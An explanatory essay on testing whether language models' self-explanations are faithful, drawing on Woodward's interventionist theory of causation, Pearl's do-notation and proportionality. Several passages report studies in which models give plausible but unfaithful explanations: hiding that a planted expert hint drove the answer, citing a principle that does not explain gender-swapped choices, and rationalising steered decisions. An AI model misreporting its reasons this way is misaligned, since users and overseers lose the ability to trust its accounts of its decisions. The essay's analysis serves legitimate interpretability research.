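# Does an explanation that changes with the decision have to be faithful? Counterfactual dependence tests and the interventionist theory of causation

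## Explanations, faithfulness and the dependence test

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. When a user asks it to make a decision (D), such as a diagnosis or an answer to an exam question, it can also write an explanation (E), the text it gives as its reason for the decision. Researchers call this text a self-explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) write in *From Plausible to Actionable* that self-explanations are attractive because anyone can read them, whereas older techniques for explaining a network's output either need too much computation for models of this size or demand specialist knowledge.

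Many researchers already rely on models' written explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers about models that write out their reasoning and used GPT-4o to classify them. In 217 of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's internal computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

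One common check on an explanation is to change the decision and see whether the explanation changes too. Interpreting a positive result requires reasoning about causes. The interventionist theory of causation, a philosophical account developed by James Woodward and others, suits experiments of this kind. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change that can affect Y only through X.

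### Reasons written before and after the decision

A model can explain a decision before or after making it. To get explanations after the decision, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and then asked why they had chosen that option, in a prompt ending with the word "Because". The model generates its explanation in a further pass through the network, which takes the earlier answer as part of its input. This pass is not guaranteed to use whatever produced the answer, and it could produce a fitting explanation from the answer alone.

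In a chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Many recent models mark off these steps with special tags, a format described in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the hypotenuse, 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

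Reasoning steps written before an answer can influence it, unlike text written afterwards, but they do not always do so. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model has fixed before the chain of thought begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early decisions in models that must choose whether to call an external tool. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal activity, could predict the choice with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the internal activity along the probe's direction flipped the choice in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the choice flipped, the chain of thought often rationalised the new one.

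The probe result alone is weaker than it looks. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns that a readable trace of the eventual answer does not show that the model currently prefers that answer, or that the preference would survive further computation. In its experiments, the answer the model would give if stopped midway changed a good deal over the chain and usually became stably correct only near the end. The steering result is better evidence, because the researchers intervened and the choice changed in response. Even so, the position of the text settles only the simple case, where a reason written after the decision did not cause it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a reason written before the decision caused it.

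### Faithfulness and plausibility

The actual reason is the factor or factors that caused D. The cited reason is the factor that E cites as the cause. E is faithful if the two agree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' profiles differ only in age, and the model gives different answers, so age made the difference. A faithful explanation should mention age.

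Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. The usual reference for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They took both terms from earlier work and objected that researchers kept conflating them. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argued that human raters cannot measure faithfulness, because raters would not need the explanation if they understood how the model worked, and without that understanding they can only judge how good it looks.

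Mayne and colleagues found a plausible but unfaithful explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave the model a traffic dilemma in which driving straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When they swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Many ethicists would recognise the principle, but it cannot fully explain the first decision. Only 5 to 15 per cent of explanations across the 18 models in the study were so misleading that they led each of five other models to predict wrongly what the explaining model would do next.

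Naming one real cause may not be enough to make an explanation faithful. Barez and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a faithful explanation names every factor that made a real causal difference and correctly describes how those factors worked together to produce the decision. A list of factors doesn't meet the second requirement, because it would read the same whether each of two factors was sufficient for the decision or both were needed. The definition does not require an account of every internal computation, only of the parts that matter causally.

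They reach this definition by way of four conditions on a chain of thought:

- Each step must be causally relevant: if the model would give the same answer with a step replaced by its negation, the step is idle.
- The conclusion must depend on the written steps and not on some unstated factor. Suppose the triangle problem comes with a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. A model may copy the 32 into its last step and never mention the hint.
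- The reasoning must be complete, leaving out no critical cause.
- It must be sound by the ordinary standards of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues say that the last condition, soundness, is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and a faithful report would then show that bad reasoning. Yet they go on to call the four conditions jointly necessary. If faithfulness means that the cited reason matches the actual one, an explanation can be faithful without being sound.

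The first two conditions concern the text's influence on the answer, so they cannot apply to an explanation written afterwards. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use "causal faithfulness" for whether the answer depends on the written rationale, and "explanatory faithfulness" for whether the rationale reflects how the model reached its decision. Explanatory faithfulness is the property in question when researchers vary a decision and read the new explanation.

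Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would be strictly faithful, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes and will go wrong on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or a given region of inputs.

### Accuracy and causal access

An explanation can also be right by luck. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which subjects could not correctly report what had influenced them, and concludes that people explain their own behaviour by applying a prior theory about what usually causes such behaviour. On this account, when the real influence happens to be noticeable and to look like a likely cause, the person's report is accurate even though they have not observed the process it describes.

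Such a report lacks causal access. An explanation has causal access when the actual reason influences it directly, and not only through the decision. Eftekharizadeh, who uses the term for language models, asks whether the cause of an answer shapes the later explanation or whether the answer alone does. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for introspective awareness, and the first three make similar distinctions. A self-report is accurate if it is true. It has grounding if it would change if the internal state were different. It has internality if the state's influence on it does not pass through the model's own earlier output. The fourth criterion requires the model to register the state internally, before or while it reports, and not merely turn the state into words. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the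 standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to, which makes the report accurate but not grounded.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a case that falls between these criteria. They asked Google's Gemini whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. At a low setting, the model correctly estimated that it was low, on the grounds that its recent responses had been consistent and focused. The temperature influenced the report through text that the model had already produced and anyone could have read. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) instead reserves the word for a process more reliable than any that an outsider could run with the same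 resources or fewer. Under either definition, such a report has no causal access in the sense just given, because it depends on the cause only through the output.

The explaining pass can also have access to what influenced the answer without reporting it accurately. Eftekharizadeh placed a sentence before each question saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. In three models this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 per cent of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert's opinion. These explanations are badly unfaithful, but they do not show that the sentence had no influence on the explaining pass, since the network might use a fact to compose its text without mentioning it.

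Causal access is also not enough for introspection in any rich sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a hypothetical network in which tampering enlarges an internal signal, and the large signal directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The tampering would cause an accurate report, but the mechanism might be an ordinary feature detector that does not represent the signal as a state of the network.

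### The dependence test

A dependence test infers faithfulness from the explanation's changing when the decision changes. In its plainest form it has four steps:

1. Record the decision D and the explanation E that the model gives for it.
2. Change the decision, for instance by editing the input, overwriting the answer or altering the network's internal state.
3. Have the model explain the new decision.
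4. Compare the two explanations. If E changed along with D, infer that the explanations are faithful.

The idea comes from what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, which is that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If explanations stand in for reasoning, then different decisions should come with different explanations. They found this assumption in other researchers' work and did not endorse it as a proof of faithfulness. They thought it was better suited to disproving faithfulness, because that takes only a few counterexamples, while proving it might require checking every possible input.

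Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) built an early version of the test in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They added noise to a model's input to see whether its answers and explanations broke down at the same level of noise. They argued that an explanation must at least be connected to the prediction, and they described their measurements as addressing necessary but not sufficient properties of faithfulness, which is a weaker claim than step 4.

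In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state how its answer would change if a hint or other cue were removed, using labels taken from an earlier version of that model. The model's behaviour drifted during training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its statements matched the new behaviour 79, 82 and 63 per cent of the time across three tasks. Guo and colleagues read this as evidence that the model had learned to couple its explanations to its current behaviour, though they say they are not claiming that it has complete access to its internal computations. Their measure checks whether the statement matches what the model does, which is more demanding than the plain dependence test of whether the statement changed.

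Much of the plain dependence test's appeal is practical, because the actual reason for a language model's decision is usually unknown. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot directly observe the decision process and must judge faithfulness by proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. Cheah and colleagues likewise use the observable influence of an edit as a substitute for internal facts they cannot see. The plain dependence test needs only two decisions and two texts, which are easy to collect, and no theory of how the network works, so anyone can run it on a commercial model through its public interface. It also doesn't rely on human raters, so it avoids confusing faithfulness with plausibility, a problem that worried Jacovi and Goldberg.

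Some researchers make weaker claims for related tests. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes objects from pictures and compares the changes in answers and explanations. It presents these tests as behavioural probes of the alignment between explanation and prediction, not as proof that an explanation reveals the model's internal reasoning path.

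### A lending model with known rules

A simple lending model is a useful example because its actual reasons are not in doubt. The model decides loan applications from two facts. Z is 1 if the applicant's postcode is on a certain list and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant does not, and 0 otherwise. The model approves the loan if Z = 1, G = 1 or both, and refuses it otherwise. It does not use income.

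A second component, a decision-only explainer, writes the explanations from the decision without using the actual reason. It writes "income is sufficient" after every approval and "income is too low" after every refusal.

| Postcode listed (Z) | Guarantor (G) | Decision (D) | Explanation (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | approve | "income is sufficient" |
| 1 | 0 | approve | "income is sufficient" |
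| 0 | 1 | approve | "income is sufficient" |
| 0 | 0 | refuse | "income is too low" |

An applicant would have little reason to doubt either sentence, since lenders commonly look at income. But the explainer receives only the word "approve" or "refuse", without any information about the applicant's postcode, guarantor or earnings.

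## Interventions, causal relevance and invariance

In the lending model, D and E change together because the explainer works from the decision. Two things can also change together when neither influences the other. The usual example is a barometer, whose reading covaries with storms because a fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the reading and often causes a storm.

Knowing what would have happened otherwise is not enough to establish that one thing causes another. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, grants that a storm depends on the barometer reading in one legitimate sense. If the barometer had read high, the pressure would have been high, and there would probably have been no storm. But turning the dial to a high reading would not prevent the storm.

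An invented example shows how much these two kinds of dependence can differ. Suppose that the pressure is low on 20 days out of 100 and the barometer reads "low" on exactly those days. Storms come on 16 of the 20 low-pressure days and on 4 of the other 80. If someone sees the barometer at "low", the probability of a storm is 16/20, or 0.8. If someone picks a day at random and forces the needle to "low", the probability is 20/100, or 0.2, which is the overall rate of storms. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, where "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed, P(storm | low) is 0.8 and P(storm | do(low)) is 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that the probabilities differ because setting the needle breaks the causal connection between the pressure and the reading.

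More observations may not help. The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with two sets of equations, and the same algebra applies to decisions and explanations. Let X measure some fact in the prompt, D how favourable the decision is, and E how favourable the explanation sounds. U and V stand for everything unmeasured.

D = 2X + U

E = X + 3D + V

Here the decision influences the explanation. Substituting the equation for D into the equation for E gives E = X + 3(2X + U) + V, which simplifies to 7X + 3U + V. Another system could have the same equation for D but produce its explanation directly from the prompt and the unmeasured influences, with E = 7X + 3U + V. The two systems produce the same values of X, D and E unless someone changes D alone, so records of their ordinary behaviour are not enough to distinguish them. Raising D by 1 raises E by 3 in the system whose explanation uses the decision,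 but does not change E in the other.

### What counts as an intervention

Changing one variable alone is harder than it sounds, and most of the work in Woodward's theory goes into defining such a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions that a process I must meet to be an intervention on X, when the question is whether X causes Y:

1. **I takes over X.** I must be the only cause of X's value, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. A hand holding the barometer needle in place does this.
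2. **I has no other route to Y.** I must not cause Y except through X. Suppose that a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because being treated makes them feel better. Giving the drug raised the recovery rate, but not by way of the drug.
3. **I does not share a cause with Y.** Nothing that affects Y by a route avoiding X may cause I. An experimenter who checks the pressure before setting the needle breaks this condition, and the needle will go on predicting storms.
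4. **I leaves Y's other causes alone.** The only causes of Y whose values may change are those on the path from I through X to Y.

In the 1997 paper, Woodward also requires that the intervention I not change how Y responds to its other causes. Adding so much noise to a network that it can no longer write coherent sentences breaks this requirement, because the explanation would then respond differently to all of its causes.

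The condition that matters most for dependence tests is that an intervention on X with respect to Y must affect Y only through X. Suppose a researcher edits a prompt, and both the decision D and the explanation E change. The edited prompt is normally still in the model's context when it writes the explanation, so the edit can affect E without passing through D and is therefore not an intervention on D with respect to E. The same edit may still be an intervention on the edited fact with respect to D, because Woodward defines an intervention relative to a particular outcome. Overwriting the model's answer while leaving the prompt unchanged comes closer to an intervention on D with respect to E.

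An influence can also be hidden when its two routes to an outcome cancel out. If we drop the unmeasured terms from the equations above and change the direct effect of X on E from 1 to −6, then D = 2X and E = −6X + 3D, so E = −6X + 6X = 0 whatever X is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes total from direct causes in such cases. X is not a total cause of E, because intervening on X alone doesn't change E, but it is a direct cause, because raising X by 1 lowers E by 6 when a separate intervention holds D fixed. Causal access is this kind of direct causation, with the actual reason as X.

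An experiment can be useful without taking full control of its variable. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied "soft" interventions, which add an independent influence on X and leave its usual causes in place. Giving people random amounts of extra money is a soft intervention on their income, because they keep whatever they earn. The steering experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues was closer to a soft intervention than to one that takes full control, since shifting a network's internal activity adds to what the prompt has already contributed.

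None of the four conditions requires a human agent, so a natural event can be an intervention. An intervention also doesn't have to be physically possible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although there may be no way to move the moon without also affecting the tides by some other route. Woodward answers that we can still use Newtonian theory to work out how the tides would change if the moon moved without those other effects. Pearl defines an intervention on X more simply, as replacing the equation for X with a chosen value and leaving all the other equations as they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger has argued that setting X in roughly this way does everything Woodward's conditions do, at least as well. The dispute matters less for neural networks than for the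 moon, because a researcher can actually overwrite a stored value.

A more common complaint is that the theory is circular. It defines an intervention in causal terms, so it cannot reduce causation to anything simpler. Woodward accepts this but denies that it makes the definition useless. To check that something is an intervention on X, one needs to know about the process that changed X and about Y's other causes, but not whether X causes Y. Testing some causal claims therefore requires assuming others. This removes part of the dependence test's appeal, which was that it needed no theory of how the network works. Treating a changed explanation as the effect of a changed decision assumes that the edit affected the explanation only through the decision, which is already a claim about how the network works.

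### A weaker and a stronger criterion

In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) sets out two versions of causal relevance, (M\*) and (M\*\*). Both concern a variable X and an outcome Y in some set of background circumstances B.

- **(M\*)** X causes Y in B if and only if there are two different values of X, x1 and x2, and two different values of Y, y1 and y2, such that *some* intervention changing X from x1 to x2 would change Y from y1 to y2.
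- **(M\*\*)** X causes Y in B if and only if there are two such pairs of values for which *every* intervention in B that changes X from x1 to x2 would change Y from y1 to y2.

The lending model shows how (M\*) and (M\*\*) can give different results. Let H be 1 for an applicant who has a listed postcode and no guarantor, and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with H = 1 gets the loan. There are three ways to set H to 0. Taking the postcode off the list leads to a refusal, but adding a guarantor or doing both does not. H causes D according to (M\*) because one of these interventions changes the decision. The other two leave the loan approved, so the change from 1 to 0 fails (M\*\*). The change from 0 to 1 also fails it, because many applicants with H = 0 already have the loan.

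One argument for (M\*\*) is that "setting H to 0" has no definite result, so a claim about what would follow from it cannot be true. But (M\*\*) also rules out claims that most people would accept. Woodward borrows an example in which Y is 6 when X is 3 or 22, and has other values otherwise. It sounds right to say that Y is 6 because X is 3, yet changing X to "something other than 3" does not always change Y, because the new value might be 22. Woodward concludes that the two criteria are alternative ways of making ordinary causal language more precise, each with drawbacks, and that neither is the correct one. He mostly works with (M\*).

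In his encyclopedia entry, he leans the other way on a related point, taking the statement "if an intervention were to set X to x, Y would be y" to require that *all* such interventions lead to y, at least within the circumstances of interest. *The Logical Form of Interventionism* distinguishes three readings of the theory in Woodward's 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*, and argues that even the best of them cannot do everything the theory's supporters want.

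In a dependence test, both criteria are easy to meet in one respect, because even (M\*\*) requires only one suitable pair of values. If overwriting "approve" with "refuse" reliably changes the explanation, D is causally relevant to E, whatever happens for a third decision such as "refer to a manager". Causal relevance also depends on background circumstances. In the lending model, the postcode is causally relevant to the decision when the applicant has no guarantor, but an applicant with a guarantor gets the loan whatever the postcode.

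### Changes that alter several things at once

The trouble with H is an instance of a more general problem that Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call ambiguous manipulation. Their example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* is total cholesterol. It is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol in the blood, HDL and LDL, so the same total can correspond to different mixtures. In their hypothetical case, HDL prevents heart disease and LDL causes it.

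| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

A doctor who brings a patient's total cholesterol to "medium" might leave the risk at 0.1 or at 0.8, depending on the drug. Spirtes and Scheines's figures imply a rate of about 0.48 in the population as a whole, so the same instruction could help or harm. A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because researchers would learn only the effect of the drug they used. The data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have done the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines think it better to report the whole range of possible effects, or to say that one cannot tell.

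These figures also show that (M\*\*) guarantees little. Only one mixture gives a low total and only one gives a high total, so every intervention that raises the total from low to high lowers the risk from 0.4 to 0.3. Total cholesterol therefore counts as a cause of heart disease even by the stricter criterion, although a medium total has no definite effect on the risk.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on which outcome one measures. In a variant of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. Both ways of reaching a medium total then have the same effect on heart disease, so the ambiguity is harmless for that outcome. They still have different effects on another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone.

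Requiring an intervention to change only its target variable would be too strict. Raising someone's total cholesterol, for example, must also raise at least one of the kinds that make it up. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) makes this point about higher-level variables and the lower-level facts that make them up. If an intervention on a higher-level variable had to leave those facts unchanged, higher-level variables could never cause anything. But an intervention must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the target variable, such as the placebo effect.

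Edits to a prompt face the same difficulty. A researcher who wants to make a patient older can change "45" to "75" or describe her as a retired grandmother. The second edit also implies that she has stopped working and has grandchildren, and either could affect the decision or the explanation. Statisticians such as Paul Holland and Donald Rubin have doubted whether race or gender can be causes, because it is unclear what changing them would involve. The question is partly easier for a language model, because replacing "man" with "woman" is a definite operation on a text and anyone can check how the model responds. It is still unclear how much else the model infers from the new word.

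### How far a relationship holds

A causal relationship may hold only within limits. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, illustrates this with a version of Hooke's law for springs:

F = −kX

X is how far someone has stretched the spring, F is the force with which it pulls back, and k is a constant measuring its stiffness. Suppose k is 100 newtons per metre and the equation holds up to a stretch of 0.1 metres. At 0.05 metres the spring pulls back with 5 newtons, and at 0.1 metres with 10. At 0.5 metres the equation gives 50 newtons, but by then the spring has lost its shape or snapped. The equation also fails at extreme temperatures, although temperature does not appear in it.

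A relationship is invariant to the extent that it still holds when interventions set the cause to other values, and stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. The overstretched spring shows a limit of invariance, and the temperature example shows a limit of stability. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, note that philosophers often call stability "invariance", while Woodward in places distinguishes the two.

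Both properties come in degrees, and neither has to be unlimited for a relationship to explain something. Woodward considers an equation that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it has received. The equation may hold for modest changes in either, and it will fail if someone heats the plant to 1,000 °C, but within its range it explains why one plant is taller than another. Coulomb's law of electric force also breaks down at distances where quantum effects matter. Woodward regards the difference between the two as one of degree, and thinks that a relationship supports deeper explanations if it holds over a wider range of interventions.

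There is also a threshold, since some very stable relationships are not invariant at all. If all the coins in a man's pocket are dimes, they remain dimes when the weather changes, but a penny dropped into the pocket does not become a dime. Woodward gives the example of the background radiation left over from the early universe, which is about 2.7 kelvin in practically every region of space. Heating one region would not change the others, so the temperature of one region does not explain the temperature of another.

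Suppose a researcher edits 10,000 prompts on many topics, and the decision and the explanation change together in nearly all of them. This shows that the covariation is stable. But if the edits could affect the explanation other than through the decision, even a sample this large doesn't show that the explanation would change under an intervention on the decision, just as a correlation between barometer readings and storms all over the world doesn't show that barometers cause storms.

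Explanations don't always need wide generality, either. Woodward discusses Mendel's law of segregation, by which each of a pair of genes ends up in half of an organism's sperm or egg cells. Some genes are exceptions and end up in more than half. He argues that the law can still explain what happens in populations where it holds, because what matters is how the particular system being explained would respond to interventions. By the same reasoning, an explanation of one language model's decision can be correct even if another model would have decided on different grounds.

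According to Blanchard and colleagues, the word "stability" may cover two different virtues, one of which they call breadth. Suppose that a certain gene makes people take risks, and that Mary, who has the gene, went bungee-jumping yesterday. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where people can afford to jump and live near a place to do it. "The gene causes risk-taking" holds in all those circumstances and many others, such as when a carrier drives recklessly instead. The second claim is broader and seems to explain more.

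The other virtue is guidance, which a claim has when it spells out the conditions that the effect depends on. Their example is again cholesterol. "High LDL causes heart disease" is better than "high cholesterol causes heart disease" because it makes explicit a condition that the other claim leaves out. It doesn't hold in more circumstances, since they assume that only LDL does harm, and on that assumption the two claims hold in exactly the same circumstances. In the lending model, "approved because of the postcode" gives less guidance than "approved because of the postcode, which matters only when there is no guarantor".

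Their account of breadth also helps explain why an explainer can look more reliable than it is. When A causes C only through B, and B has other causes, the link from B to C is usually broader than the link from A to C. Pregnancy and smoking can each cause a blood clot in the lungs by causing thrombosis, so thrombosis leads to such clots in more circumstances than pregnancy does. Likewise, in the lending model, changing the decision changes the explanation for every kind of applicant, while changing the postcode does so only for those without a guarantor. A dependence test observes the broader link, from decision to explanation, but faithfulness depends on whether the explanation gives the actual reason for the applicant's decision.

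### What one changed case leaves out

Software that explains automated decisions often gives only one altered case in which the decision would have been different. In an example from White and d'Avila Garcez's *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021), a bank's model refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who is 45, has a degree and earns $32,000. The software's explanation is that he would have got the loan if he had earned $35,000. Supporters of this approach hope it will help people understand a decision and change it.

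White and d'Avila Garcez use Woodward's theory to argue that such a case is not an explanation. On that theory, an explanation needs both the actual value of the cause and a general relationship between cause and outcome that holds under some interventions. Mr Jones learns from the altered case that a higher income would have helped, but not how the outcome varies with income. Income may have no effect until it reaches exactly $35,000. Perhaps $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. He also doesn't learn how much income mattered compared with everything else.

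Suppose someone knows only that the lending model approves an applicant with a listed postcode and no guarantor, and that it would reject the same applicant without the listed postcode. Two rows of the table are still unknown, so four possible rules fit both results. The lender might approve anyone with a listed postcode, anyone with a listed postcode or a guarantor or both, only applicants with a listed postcode and no guarantor, or only applicants with exactly one of the two.

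As a remedy, White and d'Avila Garcez recommend pairing altered cases with an equation that describes how the model behaves near the original case. Their program, CLEAR, makes many small changes to the input, runs the model on each and fits an equation to the results. It also reports how closely the equation matches the model. In one example, the model gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to "married" raised this to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04. They admit that an accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank customer, who may only want to know which facts counted most.

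Their title goes a little too far if the question is only what caused the decision. If changing income from $32,000 to $35,000 is an intervention and it reverses the decision, then income is causally relevant by (M\*), which is worth knowing. But the limitation they describe applies equally to a dependence test that compares only two decision-explanation pairs. A single clean intervention on D can show that D matters to E, but we need more cases to learn how E responds to other decisions or whether it also depends on facts in the prompt.

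### Causes as processes

The main rival to this approach is the view that a cause must produce its effect through a continuous physical process that passes on energy, momentum or some similar quantity, as when a thrown stone breaks a window. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe have defended versions of this view.

The two approaches often agree, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases where they do not. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, no process runs from the gardener to the plant, but an interventionist still counts the failure as a cause because watering would have saved the plant. The same disagreement could arise if an applicant with an unlisted postcode and no guarantor is refused a loan but would have been approved with a guarantor. A process theorist must either deny that the missing guarantor caused the refusal or find something physical that stands in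 for it, such as a zero stored in the computer's memory.

Nancy Cartwright objects that interventionists let a single test of causation override every other, including whether a process is present. She prefers different criteria for different causal claims. According to the encyclopedia, however, she has not produced an uncontroversial case in which another criterion gives a better result.

None of this justifies the inference from covariation. No process carries anything from the barometer's dial to the storm, so a process theorist also denies that the reading is a cause. If a prompt shapes a decision and an explanation separately, the process theorist likewise denies that the decision caused the explanation. When the model uses its earlier answer to write the explanation, a physical process connects the two, and a process theorist can agree that D helped to produce E. But the decision-only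 explainer in the lending model also works by such a process, and its explanations are false.

Looking for processes also does little to identify the actual reason. Every word of a prompt takes part in the network's computation, including words that make no difference to the answer, so a physical connection does not show which words mattered. The account of mechanisms in Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) includes processes but still relies on interventions. On this account, a mechanism consists of parts that behave according to relationships invariant under interventions, and it must be possible in principle to change one part's behaviour without changing the others'. A researcher who accepts this account and traces a path through a network still has to intervene on its parts to find out what each contributes.

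## Proportionality: how much detail a cited cause should carry

A causal claim can be true and still describe the cause in too much detail or too little. In a standard example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets sees a scarlet one and pecks. "It pecked because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was scarlet", since a crimson target would have had the same effect. In Yablo's terms, the redness is more proportional to the pecking. A model's explanation also cites its reason at some level of detail, and a dependence test doesn't check whether that level is right.

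### Yablo's two conditions

Informally, as Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, puts it, the effect should require the cause and the cause should be enough for the effect. Woodward restates the formal definition, which compares a cause with more general and more specific versions of itself. A cause C is proportional to an effect if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. **The effect requires C.** Take any more general version of C. If that had been present without C, the effect would not have occurred.
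2. **C is enough.** Take any more specific version of C. If C had been present without that, the effect would still have occurred.

"Red" meets both conditions. "Coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a target of another colour. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would still have pecked at another shade of red.

"Scarlet" meets the second condition, because a slightly different scarlet would have worked just as well. It fails the first, because the pigeon would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. "Coloured" meets the first condition but fails the second. Being coloured was not enough, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target.

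The conditions compare a cause only with versions of itself. Yablo considers a stronger rule, superproportionality, which would require a cause to pass the same comparison with every other candidate. He argues that hardly anything would pass. If each candidate has a 50 per cent chance of making another unnecessary, there is a 56 per cent chance that neither of two candidates passes and a 98 per cent chance that none of five does. The stronger rule would also disqualify the red target as a cause of the pigeon's peck, because a later signal in the pigeon's brain would produce the peck with or without the target. Under the same rule, no word in a prompt could count as a cause of a model's decision, because some later state of the network always comes in between.

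Yablo writes that a cause produces an effect "only if" the two conditions hold, which suggests that "scarlet caused the pecking" is false. But he also says that we want causes to be proportional as far as possible, which sounds more like an ideal. In Woodward's version, proportionality is an ideal.

### Woodward's version

Woodward restates the problem using two variables, one with the values red and not red, and the other with the values scarlet and not scarlet. By (M\*), a variable is causally relevant if at least one suitable intervention on it changes the effect. Changing the target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, so the claim that scarlet causes the pecking is true.

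The scarlet claim is still worse than the red one. Woodward explains why by distinguishing falsity, which is describing a dependence that doesn't exist, from omission, which is leaving out one that does. The scarlet claim commits omission because it leaves out that the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. In *Proportionality*, a later summary of his view, Woodward adds that it would be false to say the pigeon pecked because the target was some colour or other, since it doesn't peck at targets of every colour.

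Woodward's criterion, (P\*), applies to competing claims about the same effect that all meet a minimal condition such as (M\*). Other things being equal, we should prefer the claims that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes. A claim can leave out more or less of this dependence, so proportionality, unlike truth, comes in degrees. This is one of his reasons for not making proportionality a condition of truth.

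An earlier version, (P), from 2010, also required different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. Woodward dropped this requirement because of the case in which X = 3 and X = 22 both make Y equal 6. Nothing is wrong with a causal relationship of that shape if it is described accurately.

Even a very detailed description of a cause can be fully proportional if it comes with the right general rule. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold 20 pounds. "It fell because it weighed 32 pounds" seems too specific on its own, but the explanation leaves nothing out if we add that anything over 20 pounds falls from this hook and anything lighter stays up. Hitchcock prefers to keep the exact weight because it also helps explain what the picture costs to ship and whether he can lift it.

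### When fine detail stops mattering

We can often ignore detail because it makes no further difference once we know something coarser. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. A detailed variable is irrelevant to an effect, conditional on a coarser one, when three things are true:

- Some interventions on the coarser variable change the effect.
- Some interventions on the detailed variable change the effect.
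- Once an intervention has fixed the coarser variable, no intervention on the detailed variable that is compatible with that setting changes the effect.

The exact shade of the target affects whether the pigeon pecks, because changing it from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking. But as long as the target stays red, changing it from scarlet to crimson has no effect. The exact shade is therefore irrelevant conditional on whether the target is red.

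This condition is demanding because *every* remaining variation must make no difference to the effect, but Woodward allows approximate versions. For example, if we know a gas's temperature and volume, the positions of its individual molecules make no difference to its pressure except in extremely rare arrangements. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that without this kind of independence we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer.

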